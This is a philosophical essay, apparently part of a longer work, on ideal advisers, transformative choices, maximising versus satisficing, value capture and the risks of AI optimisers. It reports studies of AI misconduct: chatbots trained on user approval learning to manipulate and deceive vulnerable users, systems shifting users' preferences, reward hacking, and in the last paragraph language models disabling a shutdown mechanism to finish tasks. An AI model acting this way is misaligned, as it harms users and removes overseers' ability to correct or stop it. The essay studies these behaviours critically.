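David Velleman had already criticised Brandt's definition of "good" in 1988 and, according to Sobel, shared the doubt that anyone could perfectly forecast all the options. The doubt extends even to facts that require no special experience. Patients favour a treatment more when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, though the two figures contain the same information. A fully informed adviser would know both figures but would still have to picture the treatment in some way, and complete information does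 not determine whether it should dwell on the survivors or the dead.

### A parliament of possible selves

These objections are most damaging to a definition, which has to give the right answer in every case. Someone who only wants a rough idea of what is good for a person could use an adviser who is sometimes wrong. The philosopher Stephen Campbell makes this point, noting that people compare lives, and ice creams, well enough without perfect precision.

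Crazy88 and the co-author develop this reply for a proposal about AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's extrapolated volition is for box B. Applied to one person, the method gives the AI evidence about what that person values, so the method only has to be accurate enough to lead to good results.

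To make it work, crazy88 and the co-author propose a parliament of possible selves, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of them would settle the disagreements among the many voices by voting, and trading votes, on what the person should do. No member would need amnesia, because each lives only one life.

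For the same reason, no member can compare all the lives, and each may misjudge those it has not lived. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a randomly selected parliament would also be mostly mad. The proposal also does not answer the fourth objection, since members who had lived much better lives could still look down on the actual person's life.

If we treat the adviser as evidence, the parliament's vote only indicates what is good for a person, and something else must make it good, as Enoch's watch example suggests. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism* accepts this and suggests studying what makes informed people want things, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. A good enough theory of these might make imaginary advisers unnecessary. A director that took this route would rely on a theory of human good and would no longer treat the person's own informed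 preferences as the final authority.

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) keeps the ideal selves but drops the attempt to merge them. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, friendship and intellectual stimulation, but most of all wants to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a conservationist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, and a violent eco-terrorist who finds the work thrilling and meaningful. All four are fully informed and consistent, and each started from Greenie's own desires.

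Horne thinks some voting rule could probably choose between them, but doubts that Greenie would have much reason to care about the result, since the winning side might agree on an action for conflicting reasons. Horne proposes instead that the actual Greenie choose which ideal self to trust, much as people appoint trustees, and that self's advice then determines what she should do. Horne argues that whichever one she picks will be well informed, even though the self making the choice is the ignorant one the theory set out to correct.

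The reply does not rule out the eco-terrorist, and Horne allows that Greenie might choose that self with a rush of recognition. The reply also means that full information does not direct the largest choice in Greenie's life, because she has to decide which sort of person to be before she has an adviser.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky would limit how far the extrapolation goes. He calls the distance short if the person would readily agree once someone explained, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks a friend should not go beyond what the person would readily agree to. An AI might go further, but should give more weight to the person's distant selves when they object than when they recommend something. For example, if our wisest future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy all cheesecakes but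 a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. An adviser following this rule could prevent many disasters but would leave much of a person's life undirected.

### Choices that change the chooser

So far the adviser has been advising someone whose outlook stays the same. The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the chooser's outlook. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes their point of view, including their core preferences (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*.

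*Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014) illustrates the problem with a person who has a single chance to become a modern vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person would gain immortality, speed and strength, but would become an undead monster. All of the person's friends and relatives have already accepted, and they say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. They are sincere, but they are now vampires, who may like being vampires whatever a human would think of it.

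An ideal adviser with a perfect forecast would know exactly what life as a vampire would be like. But a human adviser and a vampire adviser could have the same forecast and still recommend different things. Parenthood raises the same problem. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. No one could have had that preference beforehand, and parents who had a different child would have come to prefer that child instead.

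Paul answers that people can choose a new life partly to discover what it is like. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes a passage from the book in which Paul values this discovery even when the choice brings hardship. That gives curious people a reason to accept the vampires' offer. But it does not help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, and people who care little for discovery may reasonably want another way to decide.

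Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the decision as a problem of aggregating selves. Each past, present and future self gets a weight, and the person chooses the life with the highest weighted average of their utilities. Suppose someone now rates a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4. If they have a child, they will come to rate parenthood at 9. If they don't, they will come to rate childlessness at 7. With a weight of $w$ on the later self and the rest on the present one, the scores are

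$$\text{parenthood: } 4(1-w) + 9w = 4 + 5w, \qquad \text{childlessness: } 6(1-w) + 7w = 6 + w.$$

Parenthood wins if $w$ is more than a half, and childlessness wins if it is less. The two options tie for someone who counts both selves equally. A perfect forecast would supply the ratings but not the weight, so someone would have to tell the adviser how much the future should count.

The sum also assumes that both selves use the same scale. The end points of a utility scale are arbitrary, so a parent's 9 might correspond to only 5 on the scale of the person who had not yet had a child. Parenthood would then score $4 + w$ and lose at every weight. Pettigrew's method clarifies the decision by showing which numbers the person needs, but nobody can work out all of them from the person's preferences.

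The same difficulty affects Thaler and Sunstein's rule that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that when a nudge leads to a transformative experience, the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. A campaign that nudged people towards parenthood could pass the test because the parents would be glad they had children, but so could one that nudged people away from it, if those who stayed childless came to value their freedom.

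In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer in such cases. They think a standard of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious questions about incommensurability. The test still works well for ordinary nudges. A driver who misses a turning because of a badly placed road sign has the same destination before and after someone moves the sign.

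### An optimiser that changes what it is supposed to satisfy

A government campaign is separate from the people it influences, but a machine that learns a person's preferences and acts on them every day could change those preferences simply because doing so raises its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who is in poor health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

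Reinforcement learning normally uses a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change in response to the machine's actions. The same action can then have different scores depending on which state does the scoring. One natural objective is to score each moment by the person's state at that moment and add up the results:

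$$U = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the machine's action, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps the machine takes into account.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that there are three steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which give these results:

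| Whose evaluation counts | Always show | Never show | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | +100 | 0 | Shows |
| Bob at the end | +300 | 0 | Shows |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 | Does nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 0 | Does nothing |
| Bob at each moment, but the system may not change him | Forbidden | 0 | Does nothing |
| Bob now, looking one step ahead | −100 | 0 | Does nothing |
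| Whichever Bob the designer thinks is right | −300 or +300 | 0 | Depends on the designer |
| Both Bobs, neither of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | Forbidden | 0 | Does nothing |

The first two objectives reward the system for converting Bob. The other five protect him from conspiracy theories, but they would also deny him swimming lessons in a different story with the same numbers. In that story, Bob is afraid of water and the system can offer him lessons. He would hate the first one and then love swimming for the rest of his life. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. Only the designer's choice of which Bob is right can give different answers in the two stories, and that choice can't be based on the numbers.

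Some of the objectives that seem safe allow harmful influence in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system that scores outcomes by those initial preferences will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and once he is a poet he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every step as a poet scores −10 by his new preferences. Scoring by the preferences Derek would have had without the system leads to the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

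A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which people enjoy at the time but which makes them lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But longer horizons also increase the gain from other kinds of influence. Over two steps, converting Bob leaves the total score unchanged, and over three it raises the total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who can change once, predictably and permanently. If the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, then a system that adds up momentary scores will make the change once its horizon is long enough.

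This problem affects Pettigrew's weighted average too. The average counts the satisfaction that a choice creates by changing the person, so a director who maximised it with enough weight on later selves would have a reason to make people as easy to please as possible. Someone choosing for themselves may not mind this, but it is more serious when a powerful director chooses for others.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, has the fewest risks. It allows the system to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that no other policy beats for one version without being worse for another. A maths tutor might pass. But whenever the versions disagree sharply, only doing nothing passes, and the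 choices where this happens are often the ones on which people most want advice.

An ideal adviser belongs in the table under the designer's choice of the right version of Bob, where Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's proposal. They assume throughout that the designer knows all of a person's possible preferences and how those preferences change, so better information would not remove the problem. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved it.

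Their model does not let people state preferences about how their own preferences should change, and this limitation may matter a good deal. If Bob is afraid of water but wishes he weren't, swimming lessons respect a wish he already has, while conspiracy theories do not. Many real cases are like this, including most therapy and education. Letting people state such preferences would not help with Paul's vampires, since a person may have no view in advance about whether to become someone who loves being a vampire.

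### Experiments and proposals since 2024

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to win users' approval. They started with a small language model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot supported a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage those desires. When only 2% of users responded this way, it learned to recognise them from clues about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

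Most of this shows a system exploiting desires that people already have. In one set of conversations, closer to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, so the result is better evidence that such training can produce this strategy than of how often it would do so with real people. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

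A system that knows one person well could do this more precisely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what its user wants towards its own objectives while appearing to serve the user. Freezing a person's preferences wouldn't solve this, because a system tied closely to what its users used to want will fit them less and less well as their surroundings change, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes.

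Several researchers have therefore tried to say which changes a machine should accept. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time and separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The machine should follow someone's later judgements if they come from thinking more carefully about the information. This is sensible advice for a machine that only observes the change, but a machine that chooses the information also influences where the careful thinking leads.

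Kanwal and Tran (2026) address that case in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider the last objective in Carroll and colleagues' table too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing, and they think influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable. Their system would aim at a person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit restricts conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer a readily available alternative.

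The second of these limits shares the weakness of "as judged by themselves", since a converted Bob would look back with approval. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and the distortion of people's beliefs. This might distinguish Bob's two stories, because only the conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs. They leave open how strict each limit should be, so a designer would still have to decide how much change is too much. Someone choosing whether to have a child may believe nothing false about either life, and a limit on false beliefs would then allow the system to steer them towards either one.

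## Living as a maximiser

Even a person who knows everything important that they want from life might do badly by trying to find the best option every time they choose. Searching takes time and money, and people get some of the things they want most by aiming at something else.

### Taking the first good option

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can hardly ever maximise, because they have too many options and can't process enough information about them. He thought they satisfice instead, which means looking at options one at a time and taking the first that reaches their aspiration level, the lowest score they will accept. This level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if nothing acceptable turns up.

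Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, give the example of a television with 400 channels. A maximiser goes through all of them and has little time left to watch anything, while a satisficer stops at the first acceptable show. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, note that satisficers can still switch if they later happen on something better, so they may move towards the best option without looking for it.

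Satisficing also requires no common unit for comparing a person's values because, as Simon pointed out, someone with several aims could set a separate minimum for each. Law and the clarinet, for example, each scored at least 4 for both security and self-expression, so someone who requires no more than that can take whichever career comes up first.

### How long to keep looking

An optimiser can answer Simon by counting the cost of searching as part of the problem. Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Flats score anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and each viewing costs 2 points in time and fares. If the best flat so far scores $r$, the next one beats it with probability $(100-r)/100$, and when it does, the improvement averages $(100-r)/2$. The expected gain from one more viewing is therefore

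$$\frac{100-r}{100}\times\frac{100-r}{2}=\frac{(100-r)^2}{200}.$$

Another viewing is worthwhile as long as this is more than 2. It equals 2 when $r$ is 80, so the best policy is to take the first flat above 80. One flat in five is that good, which means five viewings on average. The flats that pass average 90 and the viewings cost 10, leaving 80. Other standards do worse:

| Take the first flat above | Average viewings | Average score of the flat | Score after costs |
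|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

Someone following the best policy behaves just like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. The difference is that the flat-hunter calculated the 80, which required knowing how the quality of flats varies and what a viewing costs. Someone new to a city knows neither. If the best flat there scored only 70, a person who held out for 80 would never stop looking, when the right standard would be about 53.

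The newcomer could view a few flats just to learn the spread. But then they would have to decide how many to view, and the best number depends on how much cities differ, which they would also have to find out. A statistician could start from a guess about the possible spreads and work out the best policy given that guess, but this calculation is harder than the original one.

Simon's adjustable standard is a crude answer to the same problem, but it works fairly well. A standard that keeps falling after disappointing viewings will end the search in any city. In the table, a standard set 20 points too low loses only 5 points, the same as one set 10 points too high, while a standard of 95 loses 22.5. A person who is unsure should therefore probably aim low.

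### Turning down something better

All this is compatible with wanting the best, because the flat-hunter stops early only when more searching isn't worth it. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that it could be rational to choose less than the best even when the better option is in plain view and has no downside. In his example, an office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. A fridge by the desk holds free snacks, and the worker would enjoy one. They aren't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling their dinner, but they leave the snacks alone because they feel fine as they are.

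Slote's worker declines the snack despite agreeing that having it would be better. This differs from the choice between law and the clarinet, where neither career was better.

Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in 1984, objected that someone who judges one option better has a reason to take it and none to take the other. If the worker values moderation or would rather keep working, then declining the snack is better for them overall, and they are still maximising. If they have neither preference, it is hard to see what they gain by declining, since they would feel fine either way and would have enjoyed the snack.

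Pettit makes a good case that nothing favours declining. It doesn't follow that declining is irrational, since some reasons make an act sensible without making it a mistake to do anything else. The prospect of a small pleasure could be such a reason. Slote's view is much less plausible when more is at stake. If someone turned down a free cure for a painful illness because they could bear the pain, we would look for another explanation. So Slote may be right about small gains to people already well off. A director who recommended the snack would be correct that it was better, but the worker could still reasonably ignore the advice.

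### Aims that fail when pursued directly

Henry Sidgwick had noticed a different difficulty, the paradox of hedonism, in *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874. Many pleasures, such as those of study, sport and friendship, come only to people who care about the activity or the friend. Someone at a party who keeps checking whether they are enjoying it will enjoy it less. So a person who always aims at as much pleasure as possible ends up with less than they could have had. Sidgwick didn't think this counted against the goal, but he concluded that a sensible hedonist should put pleasure out of mind much of the time.

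Peter Railton developed this idea in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his play. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. He follows the advice, plays better and comes to love tennis for its own sake, although he would have dropped the plan if it had made him play worse. Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" takes the same approach to life. He is devoted to his friends and his work and rarely thinks about his own happiness, but he would change his way of life if he believed another would make him happier.

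Railton uses maximising to judge a whole way of life, but gives up on directing every choice to the best option. He applies this to a person whose standard is everyone's good instead of his own happiness. Juan and his wife live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, although the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to help dig a well. Railton argues that the trip may be the worse act by Juan's own standard and still come from the best character he could have. No character available to him would produce the best act every time, and one that compared every fare with what the money could do for charity might do less good over a lifetime.

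A commitment may still be real even if the person would drop it for something better, though a critic could disagree. Most commitments have conditions, and few people would think more of a husband who would stay in a marriage however miserable it made both partners.

A more practical difficulty is deciding how often to check. Reviewing a marriage every week damages it, but a person who never reviews it has stopped applying the standard. The right interval depends on how likely things are to go wrong, which is hard to know without checking, as in the flat-hunter's problem. A director could check instead and interrupt only when the person's life was going badly. The person could then become absorbed in their friends and work, but the director would be settling very few of their choices.

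### Whether maximisers are less happy

Sidgwick's paradox is partly a psychological claim, and researchers have tested a similar one. Schwartz and colleagues turned Simon's distinction into a personality scale, in which people rate how far they agree with 13 statements such as "I never settle for second best". In seven samples totalling 1,747 people, including students, nurses and potential jurors, higher scorers tended to be less happy (a correlation of −0.25), more depressed (0.34) and more prone to regret (0.52).

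The correlation of −0.25 between maximising and happiness is modest. Maximising accounts for about 6% of the variation in happiness, and among 401 Canadian students the correlation was only −0.10. When Schwartz and colleagues allowed for regret, the correlation shrank to −0.08, so regret may explain most of the link. They did not claim to have shown causation, and unhappiness could well lead people to keep looking for something better.

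The study by Iyengar and colleagues followed final-year students as they looked for jobs. At the start, 548 students at 11 colleges and universities filled in a version of the scale, and 56% answered the last survey the following May. The half who scored higher on maximising found jobs with an average starting salary of \$44,515, against \$37,085 for the rest, but were less satisfied with them, at 7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point scale. The gap in salary is about half a standard deviation and the gap in satisfaction about a third.

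The maximisers' higher salaries held after Iyengar and colleagues allowed for university rank, subject and grades, which might have explained them. Their lower satisfaction was associated with fantasising about other jobs and wishing they had pursued more options. Both main results rest on only about 125 students. The students rated jobs they hadn't started, so the study measured how they felt about their choice, not how the work turned out. Whether the maximisers did well depends on what they wanted, since they earned more but were less satisfied.

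Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, attribute the link between maximising and unhappiness to the scale used to measure maximising. Some of its statements are about finding it hard to write to friends or fantasising about a different life, which have little to do with wanting the best option. They wrote a narrower scale of nine statements about that aim and gave both scales to 191 students. Scores on the original scale had a correlation of −0.24 with life satisfaction, compared with 0.04 for the new one. The new scale also better predicted how much the students said they had searched before real decisions, such as choosing a college. Students who scored higher on it were still somewhat more prone to regret.

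By 2016 there were 11 published scales for measuring maximising. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed them and proposed that maximising combines a goal, getting the best, with a strategy, searching through the alternatives. They treat regret and difficulty in deciding as causes or results of maximising, not as parts of it. *Way of making choices*, a study of 514 people in Slovakia, measured the goal and the strategy separately. People who searched more were more depressed and less happy, but high standards had no relation to wellbeing. This fits the example of the flats, where the burden comes from the viewings rather than from wanting a good flat.

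The combined evidence is also mixed. Belli (2018) pooled results from 57 papers in *Going to Extremes* and found that maximising correlated only weakly (−0.10) with positive measures of wellbeing, such as happiness and satisfaction. The correlation with negative measures was 0.48, but these included regret, which many psychologists regard as close to maximising itself. Studies that used Diab and colleagues' scale tended to find slightly higher positive wellbeing among maximisers, and maximisers in general scored higher on measures of meaning and self-fulfilment. Results varied widely between studies. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) analysed a larger set of 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*. They treat lower wellbeing among maximisers as established, but find that the deficit is smaller when people focus on the process of choosing rather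 than the outcome.

Almost all of this evidence is correlational, but Diab and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which researchers had some school leavers use a decision aid that took them carefully through the features of different colleges. These students were more satisfied with their choice than a control group, so careful comparison doesn't have to make people unhappy. It may matter that a decision aid comes to an end, whereas a maximiser can go on comparing after the decision.

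Few people seem to maximise in every area of life. *Yes! Maximizers Maximize Almost Everything* reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.29 between a general tendency to maximise and maximising in each of five areas. Participants maximised most in health and least in experiences and services. This seems sensible, since a longer search is worth more when the options differ more in value. The studies offer little evidence that wanting the best makes people miserable, but rather more that endless searching and looking back on past choices do.

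### When a score replaces the value

The maximisers in the job study also relied more on outside sources, including company rankings and comparisons with classmates. This partly explained their higher salaries, but it may also have led some of them to judge jobs by standards that were not quite their own. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes this danger, which arises when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life.

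Nguyen's first example is a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a long holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but only the steps came with a score.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how a magazine's ranking of American law schools affected applicants. Before the ranking, applicants had to find out what each school aimed to do, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had good reason to care about rank, since employers read the rankings too, but according to Espeland and Sauder, most seemed to care about the rank itself.

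Nguyen accepts some uses of scores. Someone who wants to feel stronger and less clumsy might follow a step target for a few months, then ask whether they feel better, and drop or change the target if they don't. The step count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, and the person remains in charge of it. In value capture, the person doesn't check whether meeting the target gives them what they wanted.

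On Nguyen's account, the harm is that the adopted measure fits the person poorly. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He came to love climbing after he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could. People can adjust their own aims in this way because they notice when they are bored or absorbed, but they can't adjust a Fitbit's way of counting or a magazine's formula. This rigidity is deliberate, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. The historian Theodore Porter gives the example of the hide, an old English measure of land equal to whatever would support a family. It measured what people cared about, but a hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only locals could apply it, whereas a distant official can check an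 acre.

But people often want to be captured by a score. They buy a Fitbit because they know the score will get them out of the house, and Nguyen accepts that it often works. Scores also help people act together. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, an interview about Nguyen's later book, Mounk points out that a neighbourhood bakery has to know whether it is making two loaves or a hundred. Nguyen agrees that some shared targets are worth the loss of nuance, such as those for cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates. He sees much less to gain from a shared measure of fitness or good music. This distinction is reasonable, because emissions add up across people in a way that enjoyment of music doesn't need to.

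Maximising makes a poor proxy more dangerous. Someone who wants 8,000 steps a day can reach the target by late afternoon and spend the evening on something else, while someone who wants as many steps as possible always has a reason to keep walking. Machines that maximise a proxy have the same problem, which is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. A person who sets a modest standard for each of several scores is therefore better protected than one who maximises any of them, even if the scores are equally crude.

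Railton's agent has some protection too, because he occasionally checks whether his way of life meets his real standard. But the check works only if he still applies that standard, and Nguyen describes a kind of capture that leaves people unable to tell whether they do. An academic may sincerely say throughout a career that what matters is truth and understanding, while judging each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. If this academic checks whether the work has served the truth, they will look at the citations, so the check will not show them that their standard has changed.

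## How far artificial agents should be optimisers

Many of the reasons maximising is a poor way for a person to live don't apply to a machine. Maximising can make people regret the options they rejected, and rating an experience can spoil it for them. A route planner has neither problem. Engineers still have good reasons to build some machines that stop short of full optimisation, and those reasons get stronger as the machine's objective leaves out more of what people want.

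### Narrow jobs

The case for optimising is strong when a machine has a narrow job. Someone has already set the objective, so nobody has to discover it. People can usually check the result, for example by timing a journey or running a proof through a proof checker. The machine is also a means to its users' ends, so it loses nothing by doing only that job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the wider use of utility functions in AI but accept them here. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single number represents their preferences well enough. Most such programs are also limited in scope. A theorem prover stops when it finds a proof or reaches its time limit. It has no representation of its own place in the world, so it can't prefer to keep running.

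Even a narrow job can involve a choice between values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes the planner in a self-driving car, which scores each path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible judgement about how to share out risk.

Researchers studying liver transplants in the United States simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel, and recorded the total deaths and the regional differences in access under each. The computer could discard any rule that another rule beat on both measures. Policymakers had to choose among the rest, because that choice depends on how many extra deaths are acceptable in exchange for more equal access.

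### Broad tasks and machines with interests

A household robot that people can ask for anything has no stipulated objective. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that go on learning after they leave the factory, so their designers can't foresee what they will learn or where people will use them. Designers who wanted to align such a robot with human values would have to decide whose values count. A short list of values would leave a lot to interpretation, and a long one would contain conflicts. The values would also change over time.

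Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible, and that maximising alignment is the wrong aim because even a closely aligned robot might do something unacceptable. They compare the designer to someone building a playground, who can't stop children from falling but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. They argue that the remaining risk of harm should be limited, justified and open to reassessment. The designer would then keep risk within a limit instead of maximising a score, but somebody would still have to set that limit.

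Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could specify a complete utility function for open-ended settings, because the relevant considerations interact and no physical computer could evaluate all their combinations. But a machine could still maximise an approximate function, as a chess program plays well without examining every possible game. The danger then depends on what the approximation leaves out.

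The case for optimising also assumes that the machine has no interests of its own. Heylighen argues that language models have none. Organisms have values because they must constantly feed and repair themselves, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that a language model wants to survive as an animal does. It gives weaker reason to think that no machine could ever have interests, because it assumes that interests come only from self-maintenance. If a machine did have interests, its designers would need to justify directing all its choices towards other people's ends, just as someone directing a human life would.

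### A good that the objective omits

Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, holds for people as well as machines. Heylighen gives the example of teachers who focus on exam scores instead of helping students understand. The effect is stronger in a machine that optimises hard.

Suppose a machine divides 10 units of resources between two goods, in amounts $x$ and $y$. Their true value to its user is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and the best division is 5 of each. But the designer leaves out $y$ and tells the machine to maximise $\sqrt{x}$.

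| Division $(x, y)$ | Proxy $\sqrt{x}$ | True value $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (6, 4) | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the machine starts with too little of $x$, the proxy and the true value rise together at first. A designer who tested it only up to (5, 5) would find nothing wrong. The next unit it moves lowers the true value to the user by only 0.02, but the last one lowers it by 0.84. Most of the damage comes at the end, when each unit adds the least to the proxy.

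*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of each of several goods but gives a machine a fixed objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so cutting one good always makes room for more of another. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could raise its score by cutting that good further.

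The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted good can fall. In the table it stops at zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Provided that the omitted good can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually bring the true value down to any given level if and only if, for every level of true value, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact. This means that the set contains its own boundary and that no good in it can rise or fall without limit.

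If the limit $x + y \le 10$ stays but either amount can be negative, whether the condition holds depends on the true value. If the true value is simply $x + y$, the machine can raise $x$ forever while $y$ falls equally fast, and the total stays at 10. The set of states worth at least 10 is then unbounded, so the condition fails and the user need not lose anything. If the true value is instead $-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$, no surplus of one good makes up for a severe shortage of the other, and the condition holds. At (5, 5) the true value is about −0.01, but if $y$ can fall to −5, the machine moves to (15, −5), where it is about −148. Many of the things people need resemble the second case, since no amount of money makes up for having no air.

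Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. Diversity is costly to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this objective, the overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two they include.

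These results assume a fixed objective and a machine that optimises it as far as possible. The person can do better by revising the objective at intervals, or by using one that accounts for the whole state of the world. Revising it requires continued attention, including to the goods that were hard to measure.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for something that is only a means to the goal can be enough to cause misalignment. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for each project it finishes, and a project takes 100 steps, so it averages 1 point per step. If the designer also gives it 5 points for each step it spends gathering supplies, it will do best by gathering supplies forever and finishing nothing.

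Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the score a machine is given, as chatbots did when Williams and colleagues trained them to win users' approval. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Several of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what a user writes.

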